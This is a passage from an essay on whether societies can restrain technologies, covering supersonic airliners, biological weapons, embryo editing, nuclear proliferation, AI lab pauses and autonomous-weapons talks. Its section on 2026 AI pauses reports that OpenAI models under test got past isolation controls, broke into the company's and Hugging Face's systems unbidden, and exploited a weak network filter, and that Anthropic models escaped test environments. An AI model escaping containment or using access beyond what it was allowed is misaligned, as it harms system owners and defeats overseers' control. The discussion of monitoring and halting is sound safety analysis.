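If AI instead takes over 10 per cent of the work each year, a strike can never stop more than an eighth of the industry. Workers become angry just as quickly but never have enough power to win.

A citizen whose labour nobody needs still has one vote, though Kulveit and colleagues fear that vote will count for less if politicians merely approve what AI recommends. Past attempts to restrain technologies can show how much people achieved through votes and persuasion when they could not stop production.

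### Supersonic airliners

Winner quotes a supporter of supersonic airliners who was certain that ever faster ones would follow. In 1963 President Kennedy committed the American government to help pay for a supersonic airliner, and Boeing later won the contract with a design meant to fly at 2.7 times the speed of sound.

In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration tested public reaction to sonic booms by having military jets make 1,253 of them over Oklahoma City in about six months. At the end, roughly a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the noise. In 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which opposed the supersonic airliner that Boeing was developing with federal money. Environmental groups joined the campaign, as did economists who objected to the subsidy, while Boeing and the trade unions lobbied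 to keep the project. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against giving it more money.

Two years later the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying supersonically over American land. The ban also damaged the prospects of Concorde, the British and French rival. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, but only 14 entered service, all with the two national airlines. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner made 55 passenger flights. Since Concorde retired in 2003, no airline has carried passengers faster than sound.

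The restraint has lasted for decades, but the American ban may end. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it, and several companies hope to build quieter supersonic aircraft.

Opponents of supersonic airliners succeeded partly because the planes had little competitive value. Concorde needed about as much fuel to carry 100 passengers across the Atlantic as a Boeing 747 needed for 400, so an airline that refused to buy it lost little. Supersonic fighters were more useful, and air forces kept buying them, but they did not keep getting faster. The F-15, which first flew in 1972, can reach about 2.5 times the speed of sound, and the F-35, which first flew in 2006, about 1.6 times. Air forces had decided that other qualities, such as being hard to detect by radar, mattered more.

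The case shows that the supporter was wrong to be certain and that a campaign can succeed when a project depends on public money. It is weak evidence that people could stop a technology that made its users much richer or stronger.

### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are a harder test of restraint because they had real military potential. American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that spraying them from aircraft could infect people over very large areas. But in November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give them up and destroy its stocks.

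The biologist Matthew Meselson had helped persuade Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, whom he knew from Harvard. Meselson argued that the United States already had nuclear weapons and gained little from developing another means of mass killing that poorer countries could copy cheaply. Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons made an international agreement easier. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them. Nearly 190 countries have joined it.

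The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The American government still accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes.

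So the restraint lasted in the United States and failed in the Soviet Union. The United States did not resume its own programme, even though American officials suspected for years that the Soviet Union was cheating. A strict version of Dafoe's theory would predict that it would resume the programme to keep up. American nuclear weapons probably explain much of this restraint, because they could deter an attack without biological weapons. The case shows that a country can give up a dangerous technology while a rival keeps it, at least when the country giving it up has a substitute.

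The decision also depended on very few people. Meselson needed access to Kissinger, and Nixon needed the authority to give an order that officials would carry out. Neither needed workers to be able to stop the economy, which counts against the idea that all restraint requires mass economic leverage. But this route is of little use to people without powerful contacts.

### Heritable genome editing

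In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. This is heritable genome editing, since the girls could pass the changes on to their children. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Many countries had already prohibited the practice. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none expressly permitted it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from spending money to consider applications for clinical trials of the practice.

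These measures did not stop He, but they kept other scientists from openly following him. A third child with edited DNA was born from his experiment in 2019, and no further such births had come to light by the end of 2025. Interest in embryo editing persists, however. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether it could be made safe.

Editing human embryos offers little competitive advantage so far. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have doctors test several embryos and choose one without it. Even if editing could make people healthier or more intelligent, a country would have to wait about twenty years for those children to start work. Governments have therefore been able to prohibit it without worrying that a rival would overtake them. This restraint has lasted for only a short time, and it would be much harder to maintain if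 editing became safe and produced large benefits.

### Which cases count as evidence

Supersonic airliners, biological weapons and edited embryos each had limited competitive value, or a good substitute, for the countries that restrained them. Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize could therefore accept all three cases and still think full automation is inevitable.

Nuclear weapons are harder for defenders of the autonomous technology thesis to explain. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Many other countries chose not to build their own because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, American pressure and military alliances. Governments have slowed the spread of a weapon with great competitive value, although they have not persuaded its main owners to give it up.

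People overestimate how often restraint works when they pick famous successes, and underestimate it when they dismiss every success as a special case. Matthijs Maas, who writes as criticalmaas, warns against the second error, one form of which he calls the "no true Scotland" argument. For example, someone might claim that every advanced civilisation invents writing. Cahokia, a Native American city near present-day St Louis, had a complex and powerful society without it. Replying that Cahokia was therefore not really advanced makes the claim true by definition. The same warning applies to Barnett and his colleagues' argument from isolated civilisations.

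A more reasonable restriction is to consider only capitalist societies, or the earlier ones that led to the industrial revolution. Heilbroner thought markets had made technology's path more regular than it was in ancient China or Rome. Maas replies that historians disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. Mining technology is the relevant evidence if cheap coal was essential, but printing matters more if the spread of ideas was. He would consider all societies and weigh each case on its own terms, though he accepts that recent societies similar to our own are usually more informative.

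Maas's rule is useful for finding out what is possible, because a single exception can refute a claim that all societies do something. It is less useful for predicting what governments or AI companies will do when they fear falling behind, since many premodern societies had no serious rivals.

Missing records may also lead historians to undercount restraint, since a technology that people abandoned as a rough idea leaves no ruins and few documents. Maas draws a comparison with an example from the historian Benjamin Breen. In the second century, the Kushan rulers built wooden towers near present-day Peshawar, perhaps more than 400 feet tall. Lightning eventually burned them down, so they are much less famous than stone buildings that survived.

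Secrecy can make restraint look more successful than it was. A historian counting successes in 1985 might have included the Biological Weapons Convention without qualification, because the scientist who revealed the scale of the Soviet programme did not defect until 1989. Jedlička also warns of survivorship bias. Societies have often corrected their mistakes in time, but those that failed to do so did not survive to describe it, and no past society faced AI more intelligent than people.

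For a fairer study, researchers would list each technology when serious opposition to it began, before anyone knew the outcome. They would record how much it seemed likely to help its users compete, then follow all the technologies for perhaps thirty years. Without such a study, we can say that people have sometimes restrained technologies, but not how often attempts succeed.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

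OpenAI has twice paused its own work on advanced AI. The first pause followed an incident described in its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. During tests of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

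*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that the company was pausing work on its most advanced models and moving resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while staff ran smaller tests.

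On 20 September an OpenAI agent with a search task exploited a weak network filter and reached a public chatbot outside its test environment. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI paused training again. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

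The second pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Removing internet access is feedback even by Ellul's strict definition, because OpenAI changed the process in which the problem arose. Monitoring is more like his purification plant, since the company has to keep running and paying for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives an idea of the expense.

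The pauses show that the managers of a leading AI company can briefly stop important work without waiting for their rivals to agree. They are also evidence against the idea that companies always put speed first. But OpenAI stopped to make repairs and then resumed the work.

The pauses also did not affect OpenAI's main products, including ChatGPT. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand for the new GPT-6 Astra model was so high in September that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI's willingness to stop training for eleven days does not show whether it would stop for a year while its rivals overtook it.

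OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, at first said it did not need to slow down because its safeguards were good enough. By late September it had also paused non-essential training and moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work, according to 北京商报. Anthropic had its own reason to pause, since its models had also escaped from test environments run by outside companies. Its decision therefore may not show that one company's restraint encourages others.

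Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a staff meeting to discuss a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, and that agreement might be difficult. In a policy statement, OpenAI has promised to support international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop". It says elsewhere that companies will need to act together and that governments will need to change companies' incentives. But promises to seek an agreement do not yet reduce the competitive pressure on a company that pauses alone.

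### Faster research and fewer people to refuse

Meanwhile, the pace of AI research has increased. In May 2026 the independent evaluator METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research, partly because a survey of how people used its model provided little evidence about the overall risk. In November METR published its own estimate using the company's internal data, and found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

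The faster research moves, the further a company falls behind its rivals when it pauses. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If they had stopped all its progress while a rival was improving at twice its earlier rate, the rival would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in 50 days. This example exaggerates the setback, because OpenAI's first pause affected only some of its training, but it shows why companies may find it harder to stop as research speeds up.

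METR's estimate covers one company and one kind of task, so it does not show that every part of AI research is moving twice as fast. Outsiders also cannot fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Competition therefore gives companies a reason to continue the acceleration and also makes it harder for the public to learn about it.

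The acceleration may also reduce the leverage of the people best placed to object. AI companies currently need their researchers, who can resign, refuse a project or warn the public. Siddiqui says that OpenAI became more cautious after resignations and warnings from former researchers, as well as the security incidents. If AI does more of the research, a company will lose less when a researcher leaves. The loss of implicit alignment that Kulveit and colleagues predict for whole societies would then begin in the companies that build AI.

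### Rules for autonomous weapons

Governments could preserve soldiers' ability to refuse orders by requiring a human decision before a weapon attacks. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion at the United Nations, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

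The agreement shows that governments are willing to negotiate, but it does not yet restrict any weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature less than three years after Nixon's announcement, when the world's most powerful country had already decided it could do without such weapons. Military powers have not reached that conclusion about autonomous weapons. A drone that can choose its own target is useful to an army whose enemy jams the radio signals between drones and their pilots.
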